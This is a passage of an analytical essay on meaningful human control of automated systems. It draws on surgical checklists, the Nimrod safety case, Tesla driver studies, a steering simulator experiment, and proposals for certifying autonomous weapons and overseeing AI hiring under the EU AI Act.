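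Enforcement in New York has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city agency now has more money and staff and a new research division, is scrutinising algorithmic decisions, and has been willing to pursue individuals as well as companies. Individual liability could make managers take control seriously if it reaches the people who set workloads and buy the software, but it will create more moral crumple zones if it stops at the employee who clicked "approve".

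## What have checklists done in surgery and aviation?

Surgery and military aviation have used written safety requirements for years, so they offer evidence on whether checklists inevitably replace judgement with form-filling. Surgeons have compared death rates before and after adopting a checklist. In military aviation, a public inquiry examined in detail how a safety document failed before a fatal accident.

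### Eight hospitals

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. An operating team goes through its 19 items aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are simple checks, such as a nurse confirming that nobody has left a sponge or needle inside the patient. Others require the team to share information. Everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps, and the anaesthetist raises any concerns specific to the patient.

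Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

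The hospitals combined the checklist with other measures. A local investigator led the work at each one, used the first round of data to find the hospital's weaknesses, and adjusted the list to fit its routines. Staff received lectures, written materials or direct guidance. Three hospitals also began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead because other things change too. Surgery may have been improving already, or the later patients may have been healthier. People also tend to work more carefully when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues did not assign operating rooms to the checklist at random, because staff would have carried the new habits from one room to another. They kept the study under a year to limit the effect of long-term trends. They also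 found that the results did not depend on whether an observer was in the room, though the teams knew about the study either way.

The results for individual hospitals offer some clues about how the list worked. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Earlier research had shown that well-timed antibiotics prevent infections, so this drop is easy to explain. At a hospital in a rich country, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, even though staff completed all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the list was introduced. This drop is harder to explain. The conversations may have helped, or the staff may have taken more care because of the study.

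### A whole province

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used this as a natural experiment. For each of 101 hospitals, they compared a three-month period ending three months before the hospital introduced a checklist with a three-month period beginning three months after. The periods covered more than 200,000 operations.

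Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. A study of this size would almost certainly have detected a halving of deaths, but it could not rule out a smaller benefit. The results were compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the fall was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in the second period.

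The two studies also covered different patients. About 60% of the Ontario operations were day cases, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals, so a smaller share of the Ontario patients were at serious risk. This probably explains only part of the difference in results, since the death rate among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%.

Ontario's result comes from a before-and-after comparison too, but surgical outcomes tend to improve over time, so a general trend should have made the checklist look better than it was. Results from a single hospital can also mislead. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three, so if only the six had published their results, readers would have seen six more successes.

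In a reply published by Longwoods, clinicians who had helped introduce the checklist in Canada said they were troubled by the study's methods and conclusions and feared the study would do patients a disservice. Two of them had led the Toronto part of the 2009 study, so they knew the checklist well but also had a stake in it.

### Completing the list and performing it

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations at first and at least 98% after that. Typically a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether the team had completed it. The main reason to doubt the figures is that the hospitals reported them themselves. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, covers an editorial that Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, wrote about the study. Either the figures were wrong and patients could learn little from the ministry's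 publishing them, or they were right and completing the checklist was not enough to produce the large benefit that the ministry had reason to expect.

Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose checklist was complete, no lower for those whose checklist was incomplete, and 57% higher for those who had none.

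This is weaker evidence for performing the list faithfully than it looks, because much of the difference probably comes from which patients got a full list. A team rushing to save a patient who is bleeding heavily may skip it, and that patient is more likely to die anyway. Reading out 19 items also seems unlikely to prevent three quarters of deaths.

As of 2014, according to Urbach and colleagues, no randomised trial had shown that the list was beneficial. Most of the studies that matched the 2009 results had combined a list with extensive team training, or used a much larger set of checklists covering the patient's whole stay. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) assessed three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. All three linked the WHO list to fewer deaths and complications, but they relied mostly on observational studies, and González Mariño rated confidence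 in their results as "critically low". In a systematic review later that year, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024) note that acceptance of the list remains limited in developing countries. Yet in the 2009 study, deaths fell most in the poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%.

The surgical checklist probably helps when a team uses it properly, though by less than the first study suggested. The evidence does not show that checklists necessarily crowd out judgement, since several items on the surgical one require it.

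### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked or overflowed into a bay that contained a very hot pipe. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, says that the crew carried out their emergency drills as trained. They had no chance, because they could not reach the fire and the bay had no automatic system for putting it out.

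The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry into the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concentrates on the aircraft's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. (Assurance cases for AI extend the same idea.) The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, and Haddon-Cave found that it had become essentially a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise. This happened even though a safety case ought to resist box-ticking better than a checklist does, because its writers have to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion.

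The fatal danger was on the list. The analysis had a number for the risk of fire from the hot pipe, Hazard H73, but nobody assessed it properly. Three organisations could have caught this:

- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with H73 in both groups. At the handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that the work was complete, and deliberately did not reveal how much was unfinished.
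- The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read the reports carefully and signed the work off. It later dealt with the remaining hazards itself and labelled H73 "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It approved the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

The project team could rely on BAE Systems' expertise and the adviser's approval, while the adviser trusted BAE Systems' account of its own work. BAE Systems had no such excuse, because it knew that it had left hazards open. But according to Haddon-Cave, people in all three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Someone who assumed this could mistake an unfinished entry for a paperwork problem and overlook the risk of fire. BAE Systems later accepted full responsibility for failings in its part of the review and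 apologised.

Thirty years without such an accident was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. A dangerous fleet with, say, a 2% chance of a fatal fire each year would still have about a 55% chance of going 30 years without one ($0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$).

The people who flew or maintained the aircraft might have questioned the assumption. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that none of them at its home base helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The writers mostly searched for old design documents that would show the aircraft was safe. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues more generally that people who set out to prove a system safe will look for evidence that agrees with them (summarised in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025).

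Haddon-Cave still wanted the ministry to keep safety cases, and called them invaluable when used properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", to remind people that they are meant to manage risk, not to assume safety. The ministry would write them itself instead of paying a contractor, give maintainers and operators a major role, and keep each one short and easy to understand. He also recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness and a culture in which people ask "What if?" and "Can you show me?". Haddon-Cave said in December 2009 that the government had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations.

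Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. That is plausible, since competent engineers would have had good reason to investigate a hot pipe next to fuel. But the inquiry examined one disaster in hindsight, and it also blamed budget cuts and constant reorganisation. Safety cases that prevent accidents don't lead to inquiries, so we can't infer from the Nimrod how often safety cases fail.

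### What separated the good results from the bad

Checklists and safety cases probably work better when the people who do the work help shape them, but these studies don't prove it. Those people helped shape the surgical list but not the Nimrod's safety case, which is an obvious explanation for the difference in results. An inspector had already told a British rail inquiry that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". In Ontario, however, hospitals that adopted the surgical list early, and so were presumably keener, did no better than the others. Almost all of the hospitals ran some kind of educational programme when they introduced the list. Nine had customised theirs, but the type of list made little difference.

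The case for observable items is stronger. If two nurses count the sponges and get different numbers, they know something is wrong. "Tolerable" has no such check, and the project team could write it beside H73 without looking at the aircraft. Nimrods had been leaking fuel for decades, so more observable evidence was available, but Chapter 13 of the Review lists the lack of any monitoring of leak trends among management's failures.

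A checklist can also get people to tell each other things they would otherwise leave unsaid. A surgeon who has to say how much blood the patient may lose gives the anaesthetist a chance to prepare. The successful studies that added team training fit this explanation, though the training might have helped without any list. Madaio and colleagues worded their AI fairness checklist with a similar aim. But wording alone can't ensure a real conversation, since a team can mumble through its introductions while doing something else.

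It also helps to have somebody who can challenge the answers, but appointing someone to do so is not enough. In the Nimrod case, QinetiQ was formally independent but did not read what it approved. Auditors can fail less obviously, by checking only that people followed the document. A former railway inspector told the same rail inquiry that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. In surgery, the challenge comes from colleagues with different jobs in the same room. They are well placed to notice a missing sponge, but less likely to catch a mistake that the whole team shares, such as the belief that an old aircraft must be safe.

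A company could borrow some of this for the hiring program. Before rejecting a group of candidates, one recruiter could say aloud what the program might have missed about each, and another could open a few applications and raise any disagreement. Both recruiters would have helped write the checklist, and someone outside their department would be able to stop the rejections. This would be better than a box marked "human review completed", but nobody has shown that it would improve decisions.

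### Where the comparison fails

Researchers could test the surgical checklist because deaths are easy to recognise and common enough to count. Nobody can count failures of moral understanding in the same way. A company rarely finds out, for example, that its recruiter rejected a good candidate. A responsibility gap may stay hidden until something goes wrong and people try to work out who is responsible. Serious weapon failures may also be too rare for anyone to learn much from a clean record, as they were for the Nimrod.

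The surgical items also rested on earlier evidence. For example, researchers knew that antibiotics given shortly before an operation prevent infections, so a hospital could be fairly confident that ticking the antibiotic item truthfully would help patients. No comparable research shows that naming a responsible person, or writing down a moral operational design domain, makes a system more responsive to moral reasons. These AI checklist items may still be sensible, but the success of the surgical list is little evidence for them.

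Surgical teams also agree about what they want. Everyone wants all the sponges removed from the patient, so the checklist only has to make sure that someone remembers to count them. But an employer and a rejected candidate may disagree about whether a program should judge people by their facial expressions at all. Reading that item aloud could reveal the disagreement, but the people in the room would still have to decide who was right, probably without the candidate there.

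## Can tracking and tracing be measured?

Researchers testing whether a system satisfies tracking or tracing have no outcome as definite as surgical deaths to count, so they measure observable proxies. In studies of partly automated cars, these have been drivers' accounts of their trips, their survey answers, and the forces they apply to the steering wheel. Any of these might be evidence of control, or of something else, such as confidence or obedience.

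### Construct validity

Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. They say a measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the concept it is named after. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic statement of the idea. In one of its examples, a researcher could measure an animal's hunger by the hours since its last meal. But if she means the body's need for food, this measure leaves out how much energy the animal has used.

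She has no perfect measure of hunger to compare hers with, so she has to look at a pattern of results. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) explains that a good measure should agree with other measures of the same concept (convergent validity) and differ from measures of concepts that the theory keeps separate (discriminant validity). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises two common faults that the psychologist Samuel Messick identified. A measure can leave out part of the concept, as hours since feeding does. It can also depend on something else, as an anxiety test does if ambitious students score highly because they care about their marks.

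Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply these ideas to tests of generative AI. They recommend asking separately whether a definition captures the idea people care about and whether the instrument measures what the definition describes. They also warn that a measure that works in one setting may not work in another, so a good measure of control over cars might work poorly for weapons or hiring programs.

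### Interviews with Tesla drivers

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to supervise them. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) analyses 99 of 103 interviews with people who used both, excluding four in German. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average and covered safety, trust and everyday use. The interviewers had not asked about meaningful human control, so the researchers had to look for evidence of it afterwards.

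For tracking, they treated reasons as expectations and considered only the safety expectations of drivers and of Tesla. Veluwenkamp's objection that tracking concerns normative reasons applies here too. They searched the transcripts for passages about four features: automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping. For each passage, they counted Tesla's expectations as tracked if the feature had behaved as Tesla's website described, and the driver's expectations as tracked if the driver expressed a feeling of safety or trust.

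Blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping met both criteria in more than 80% of the passages about them. Emergency braking and collision warnings did worse. One driver was grateful that the car had braked for a vehicle that stopped suddenly, but others described "phantom braking", when the car brakes for nothing. Another said they had to take over at motorway speed to keep the car from driving over a piece of wood. These failures match the two halves of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test for tracking, since a car should respond when there is an obstacle and not otherwise. Sometimes a feature worked as described but the driver still felt unsafe, for example when the car stayed in its lane but passed very close to parked vehicles.

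The researchers took their criteria for tracing from Tesla's instructions to drivers. Each count below is the number of drivers who mentioned that point, and one driver could mention several.

| Part of tracing | Tesla's instruction | What drivers said |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Keep your hands on the wheel | 39 used both hands, 13 used one, and 16 said it depended on the mode |
| Knowledge | Stay alert | 17 described watching their surroundings, 7 discussed their attention on motorways, and 26 said it depended on the mode |
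| Capability | Be ready to correct the car | 19 described being ready at the wheel and 10 at the pedals, and 28 said it depended on the mode |
| Moral awareness | Remain responsible for the car | 19 agreed |

Drivers tended to be more careful with FSD Beta, which they used in cities and considered riskier, than with Autopilot on motorways. Some admitted putting weight on the steering wheel so that the car would register their hands. Suryana and colleagues conclude that the two systems "do not fully satisfy" the requirements of meaningful human control.

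The evidence on tracking supports that conclusion, because a few clear failures are enough to show that a system doesn't track safety reasons fully. It can't show how often the features fail, because the 80% is a share of interview passages, and people are more likely to mention a frightening trip than an ordinary one. The measure also covers only part of the concept, as Suryana and colleagues acknowledge, because it leaves out other road users and every expectation except safety. A driver might feel perfectly safe in a car that passes too close to cyclists.

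The tracing criteria are weaker because they mostly measure whether drivers obey Tesla. One driver kept both hands on the wheel "mostly so I don't get dinged", which shows an understanding of the penalty but not necessarily of the car. Another driver might know when the car fails and still steer with one hand. The evidence of moral awareness has a similar problem. One driver accepted responsibility because blaming Autopilot would lose the case in court, but someone can expect to lose a case and still think the verdict unfair. The researchers also kept only categories that at least five drivers mentioned, so if four or fewer had denied responsibility, the results would not have included them.

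A more basic problem is that the researchers tested only the driver, because Tesla's guidelines make the driver responsible. Tracing can be satisfied by anyone involved in the system's design or use. A Tesla engineer who knew the system's limits and recognised her own responsibility could satisfy it even if every driver were inattentive. The interviews therefore show that many drivers are poor candidates for tracing, but not that tracing fails. A measure that relies on the company to say who is responsible also risks making the driver a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures the driver had little control over.

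### Feeling safe when the car gets it wrong

An earlier analysis of the same interviews casts doubt on using drivers' feelings as a proxy for tracking. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, found passages in which drivers described how the car accelerated, braked, changed lanes or kept its lane, and also how they felt about it. The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver expected. They counted the following mentions of safety:

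| Driving task | Felt safe, reasons tracked | Felt safe, reasons not tracked | Felt unsafe, reasons tracked | Felt unsafe, reasons not tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Braking | 19 | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| Changing lanes | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Keeping lane | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 41 | 13 | 0 | 37 |

Whenever drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to track their reasons. But they also felt safe in 13 of the 50 cases in which it failed, so a regulator who relied on complaints would have missed about a quarter of these failures. Trust followed a similar pattern. Drivers expressed trust 24 times, 22 of them when the car tracked their reasons, and lack of trust 10 times, 9 of them when it did not.

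The exceptions have sensible explanations. One driver felt "very safe" despite sudden braking because they kept a foot on the accelerator and could override the braking at once. That readiness matters for control, but the feeling of safety it gave the driver is little evidence of whether the car was tracking anything. Other drivers had had so many good experiences that an occasional mistake didn't worry them.

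Some of the exceptions may also have been misclassified. One driver was impressed when the car moved into a lane that did not look faster but proved faster 10 seconds later. The researchers counted this as a failure to track the driver's reasons, because the driver had not expected the manoeuvre. On Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale, though, the car failed to track a proximal reason but served a more distal one, the driver's wish to get ahead.

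The strong agreement between feelings and tracking is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers judged both from the same passages. If a driver said the car felt unsafe because it braked too late, they would naturally record both a feeling of danger and a failure to track. Convergent validity needs more independent evidence, such as recordings from the car. The researchers state that failures in dangerous situations always led to low trust and a feeling of danger, but one of their examples seems to contradict this. A driver had to brake when a lorry with a long trailer turned into the lane, yet still described feeling comfortable and relaxed. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that drivers' perceptions may not match what happened on the road, and that a keyword search misses drivers who make the same point in other words.

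### A simulated car that fails without warning

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (May 2026) reports an experiment that collected both kinds of evidence. Twenty-four drivers aged 23 to 36, all from the student and research community in Delft, wore virtual reality headsets and steered a simulated car along 1.4 kilometres of rural road. The car kept to 50 km/h, and they had to overtake slower traffic without hitting oncoming vehicles. At some point on every automated trip, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have crashed if the driver had not stepped in.

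Each driver made one trip with manual steering and then four in each of two control modes. In haptic shared control, the driver and the car turn the wheel together, and the driver feels the car's force. In traded control, the car stops steering when the driver pushes hard enough, and gradually resumes after about a second of light pressure.

The researchers recorded telemetry, which is data about the movement of the car and the steering wheel. From it they calculated, among other things:

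- how quickly the driver reacted to the failure;
- how much the driver and the car pushed the wheel in opposite directions;
- the driver's strongest push on the wheel;
- how smoothly the car moved;
- how close in time it came to hitting the motorcyclist;
- how often the driver took over.

After each automated trip, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five were based on the four properties: the driver had sufficient control, the car understood the driver's intentions, the driver understood the car, the two were working together, and the driver felt responsible. The other two were about safety and trust. The researchers left out the moral operational design domain because it was the same in both modes.

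The data supported only one of the 15 predicted links between the telemetry and the ratings. When the driver and the car pushed against each other more, drivers were less likely to feel that the car understood them. Contrary to another prediction, drivers felt more in control on trips where they reacted later to the failure. There was no clear evidence for the other 13 links.

The reversed link could be due to chance. If there were no real connection, a result at least that strong would occur about 1.4% of the time, so finding one among 15 tests would not be very surprising. If the link is real, complacency might explain it, because a driver who feels in control may pay less attention. The researchers doubt this because shared control produced both a stronger feeling of control and faster reactions than traded control. But their analysis had already allowed for the difference between the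 modes, so complacency could still explain the link within each mode. They also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like control. Under either explanation, the feeling of control would be misleading in an emergency.

The researchers point out that the one confirmed link has its own validity problem. The car tried to follow the same recorded path whatever the driver wanted, so a high rating for mutual understanding meant only that its steering felt agreeable. They conclude that designers may be able to create a feeling of mutual understanding through careful tuning, without making the car more responsive. That could make a car more pleasant to drive, but it would be a reason not to use the rating in a regulatory test. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models to grade other models' output, lists the consequences of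 using a measure as one aspect of its validity. If regulators rewarded cars for making drivers feel understood, manufacturers could adjust the steering feel without improving tracking.

Comparing the two modes produced better results. With shared control, drivers reacted faster, pushed less hard, took over more often and had more time left before a collision. They also gave higher ratings for having sufficient control, understanding the car and working together with it. The researchers had not predicted these differences and treat them as exploratory. Some of the behavioural differences may come from how the measures were defined. The researchers counted a takeover in shared control whenever the driver and the car began to push against each other, but in traded control only when the driver pushed hard enough to disengage the automation. They also identified the driver's first reaction differently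 in each mode. The time to collision is more convincing because they calculated it the same way for both.

The researchers call their results "preliminary evidence" for their evaluation method rather than general findings about drivers. They also warn that people may report feeling in control when they have little ability or authority to change what happens.

### Why behaviour can't establish tracing

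Suryana's June 2026 dissertation includes the Tesla studies and a version of the simulator experiment. It concludes that telemetry can capture aspects of tracking during particular interactions, but that behaviour alone is not enough to infer tracing.

The claim about tracking is reasonable if we read "aspects" literally. When a driver pulls the wheel left while the car pulls right, the car is failing to follow a proximal reason. Low conflict is harder to interpret, because a sleeping driver produces none. The dissertation also says that measures such as steering conflict and reaction time were "closely linked" to drivers' perceived control and trust, which is too strong for an experiment that confirmed one of its 15 predictions. Telemetry records only what happened, not what the car would have done if the reasons had been different. The experimenters could have tested tracking more directly,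 for example by asking a driver to repeat a trip with a carsick passenger and checking whether the car took the bends more gently. Their car would have failed this test because it could not adapt its path.

The claim about tracing follows from the definition of tracing, which concerns what a person understands, or could understand, rather than what anyone does. Suppose two drivers both swerve away from the motorcyclist after 0.8 seconds and produce identical telemetry. One knows that the car often misses motorcycles and accepts that watching for them is her job. The other is simply startled and thinks any crash would be the manufacturer's fault.

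The recording also contains nothing about the engineers, who may be better candidates for tracing than either driver. Even flawless driving by the car would not show that the tracing condition is met, because a system can satisfy tracking and still fail tracing.

The experiment adds only a little support. The researchers found no evidence that drivers who took over more, or moved the car further from its planned path, felt more responsible. With 24 drivers, they could easily have missed a modest effect. They also asked only one question about responsibility, which covered awareness of it but not whether anyone could trace an outcome back to a human decision. Ratings of responsibility were high in both modes, but the experimenters had told drivers beforehand to intervene when the car behaved unsafely, so the ratings may partly show that drivers remembered the instruction.

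Behaviour can still be evidence that a particular person falls short. A driver who puts a weight on the steering wheel is probably not taking the job of supervising seriously. Asking drivers to predict what the car will do would test their technical understanding more directly than checking where their hands are. Researchers could show a driver 20 video clips, each stopped just before the car acts, and ask what it will do next. A driver who predicts 19 correctly understands the car better than one who predicts 11, which is barely better than guessing if each clip has two possible outcomes. Moral understanding would be harder to test, because most people know what they are supposed to say about responsibility.

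### "Fully under meaningful human control"

Suryana's proposition that nobody will ever hear a system called "fully under meaningful human control" is more interesting if it means that nobody will ever be able to say this truthfully. Taken literally, it is probably false, since a company could make the claim in its marketing. Suryana gives no separate argument for the proposition, but another proposition in the same list describes meaningful human control as a guiding principle for design and "not an end-state".

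Nobody could support the claim that a car on a public road fully meets the tracking and tracing conditions. To show that it fully tracks the relevant reasons, someone would need a complete list of the people affected and their reasons, and would have to know how the car would respond to each reason in untested situations. People's reasons also change after the test. Tracing looks easier to establish in full because it requires only one suitable person, but that person's understanding is also a matter of degree, and no engineer knows everything a learning system might do. For a very simple system in a closed setting, such as a machine that sorts parcels by weight, "fully" might be a harmless exaggeration.

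Measurement is still useful. Engineers can tell which of two bridges is safer, even though nobody can say that either is perfectly safe. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* interprets the 2025 Tesla study as a way to locate failures rather than produce a compliance score. Drivers reported more trouble with emergency braking than with blind-spot monitoring, so Tesla's engineers know where to look first. The simulator researchers suggest that regulators could use such experiments to request design changes or more training.

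A partial ranking is safest when one design does at least as well on every measure and better on some. Shared control came close to this in the simulator, at least with the two modes as the researchers built them. If each design does better on some measures, someone has to decide which measures matter more, as with the weighted scores for overtaking a cyclist. Even a design that ranks clearly higher may be worse in a way that nobody measured. Shared control might be more tiring on a four-hour journey, for example, but the simulated trips each lasted less than two minutes.

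Cronbach and Meehl give a more hopeful reason to start with poor measures. People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable. They began to trust the mercury thermometer partly because it roughly agreed with touch, and also because different observers got the same reading and the melting points of materials came out consistently. Eventually physicists explained why it worked, and people came to trust it more than touch. Drivers' feelings of control might likewise be a rough first guide that better measures later replace.

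People could develop the thermometer by relying on touch because touch was usually right about temperature. It is not yet clear that the feeling of control is usually right too, since drivers in the simulator felt more in control when they reacted late. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with more drivers to check whether this reversed link appears again. If it does, researchers should stop using the feeling of control as a stand-in for control and treat a driver who feels in control but reacts slowly as a warning sign.

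## Can a system be certified as under meaningful human control?

Suppose that researchers develop good measures and an assessor verifies that a hiring program has all four properties. She still can't conclude that the program is under meaningful human control, because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the properties necessary but not sufficient. Completely lacking one rules control out, but having all four does not prove it. (Every horse has four legs, but so do most tables.)

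Even a failed checklist item may not rule out meaningful human control, because assessors usually check a proxy for the required property, such as a training certificate as a proxy for understanding. A recruiter without the certificate may understand the program very well because she helped to design it. A failed item is therefore a reason to investigate whether the property itself is absent, since only that would rule out control.

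Passing can be evidence of control, but its strength depends on how often uncontrolled systems also pass. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of 300 hiring programs is either under control or not, and that 100 are under control and all of them pass. If half of the other 200 also pass, a program that passes has a 50% chance of being under control. If only 10 of the other 200 pass, the chance is 100 in 110, or about 91%. Nobody knows how often uncontrolled systems pass a check for the four properties. To find out, researchers would need another way to tell which systems are under control.

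### How the parts work together and change

Van Diggelen (2023) explains in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that human control is much harder for an inspector to detect than a banned chemical in a weapon. Control is a relation between people, technology and context, and it emerges from their interactions over a long period. An assessor can therefore approve every part and miss a fault in how the parts work together.

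Suppose the recruiters rely on the hiring program's developers to remove any bias, while the developers rely on the recruiters to report it. An assessor who interviews them separately will find competent people with enough authority, yet nobody is looking for bias. The Nimrod's project team and its independent adviser relied on other people's work in much the same way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists monitoring communication between frontline operators and developers as a possible task for a compliance officer. An assessor could test this communication by reporting an invented fault to a recruiter and seeing whether the report reaches a developer.

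A test result also applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. Liu and Xu give the example of an online shop whose pricing AI updates its strategy every hour while managers review it once a day, so by the next review the version they approved is 24 updates old.

The overseer can change as well. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an intensive-care program that predicts which patients are in danger. Through long use, she comes to assess danger in the program's terms, even when she overrules it, which makes her a less independent check. She might pass a test of independent judgement in her first month and fail the same test two years later, even though the software hasn't changed.

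### Certification in place of control

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposes demanding "meaningful human certification" of weapons instead of meaningful human control. She objects that control could mean launching a weapon from thousands of miles away, or watching it until impact with the ability to call it off. She doubts that either is meaningful, because people in combat have too much information and too little time.

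One of her examples is from 1994, when American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but a colleague on the same aircraft, who was talking to the pilots, did not know they had been cleared. People made every decision, and one investigation counted 130 human errors.

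Certification would have two layers. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is lawful under specified conditions. The manufacturer and the military would then have to show, through objective and rigorous tests, that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. That includes responding to unexpected events and obeying the rules of engagement. Cummings thought that the Tomahawk cruise missile already met this test for fixed, well-mapped buildings, but that weapons using machine learning to find moving targets did not. She also wanted to end American weapons manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

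Heller (2023), an international lawyer, defends her proposal in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that people who program and activate a weapon decide before the battle, when they are calmer, less tired and less hurried than someone supervising it in combat. He cites an experiment in which anxiety almost doubled police officers' wrong decisions about whether to shoot, to nearly 20%. Reliable machines also make supervision worse, because people check them less.

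But calm people make mistakes too, as another of Cummings's cases shows. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse and the review had missed the error. Planners normally choose such targets days or weeks ahead. Even a perfectly certified weapon would have hit the same building. Cummings replies that accountability for such an error is quite clear, which helps with tracing but would not have protected the people in the embassy.

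Cummings also acknowledges that nobody has solved the certification problem. Engineers could not predict when a computer vision system would misidentify something, and did not know how to test for all its possible errors. Machine vision has improved since her critical 2019 assessment, but better average accuracy does not remove the problem, because a certifier needs to know how the weapon will behave in situations the testers did not think of.

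Schwarz and Renic (2025) make this point against Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They note that part of his evidence that machines can recognise weapons comes from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed guns in places like shopping malls. Developers often test such products in very limited settings, and small differences on a battlefield can change how a system behaves. Cummings's demand for tests in similar circumstances would exclude this kind of evidence, though it is unclear whether anyone could stage such tests. Schwarz and Renic also deny that effectiveness is the only standard, since a machine can't understand what it means to take a life, and no performance test could answer that objection.

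A "better than humans" standard can also hide who suffers from the remaining mistakes. Suppose a weapon misidentifies 2% of the people it encounters, compared with 4% for soldiers, but almost everyone it misidentifies is a farmer carrying tools. The weapon would meet the standard on average while failing to respond to an obvious moral reason. A certifier would have to set limits for particular groups as well as for the total, which would require somebody to choose the groups.

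Cummings objects mainly to real-time control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a distant designer to be in control, and Cummings writes that the most meaningful control is deciding in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. Her tests could provide evidence that a system meets their tracking condition, and her certifiers could be among the people to whom its actions are traced. Liu and Xu want to extend certification to automated driving, where crash statistics allow some comparison with human drivers. Certification seems harder to apply to hiring, where employers and candidates may disagree about what makes a decision better.

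### Checklists and experiments

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and someone has to test whether they can. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes approaches ranging from simple checklists to experiments.

A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether somebody has told the overseer about automation bias. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes similar items, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* adds questions about when oversight takes place in the hiring process and how overseers learn of anomalies. An auditor could work through such a list cheaply.

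Langer and colleagues worry that a completed checklist may lead people to assume that oversight works. The list also has no clear end, because an auditor could always add another item, such as a maximum shift length or a particular skill. But without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify whatever it did as the best possible option.

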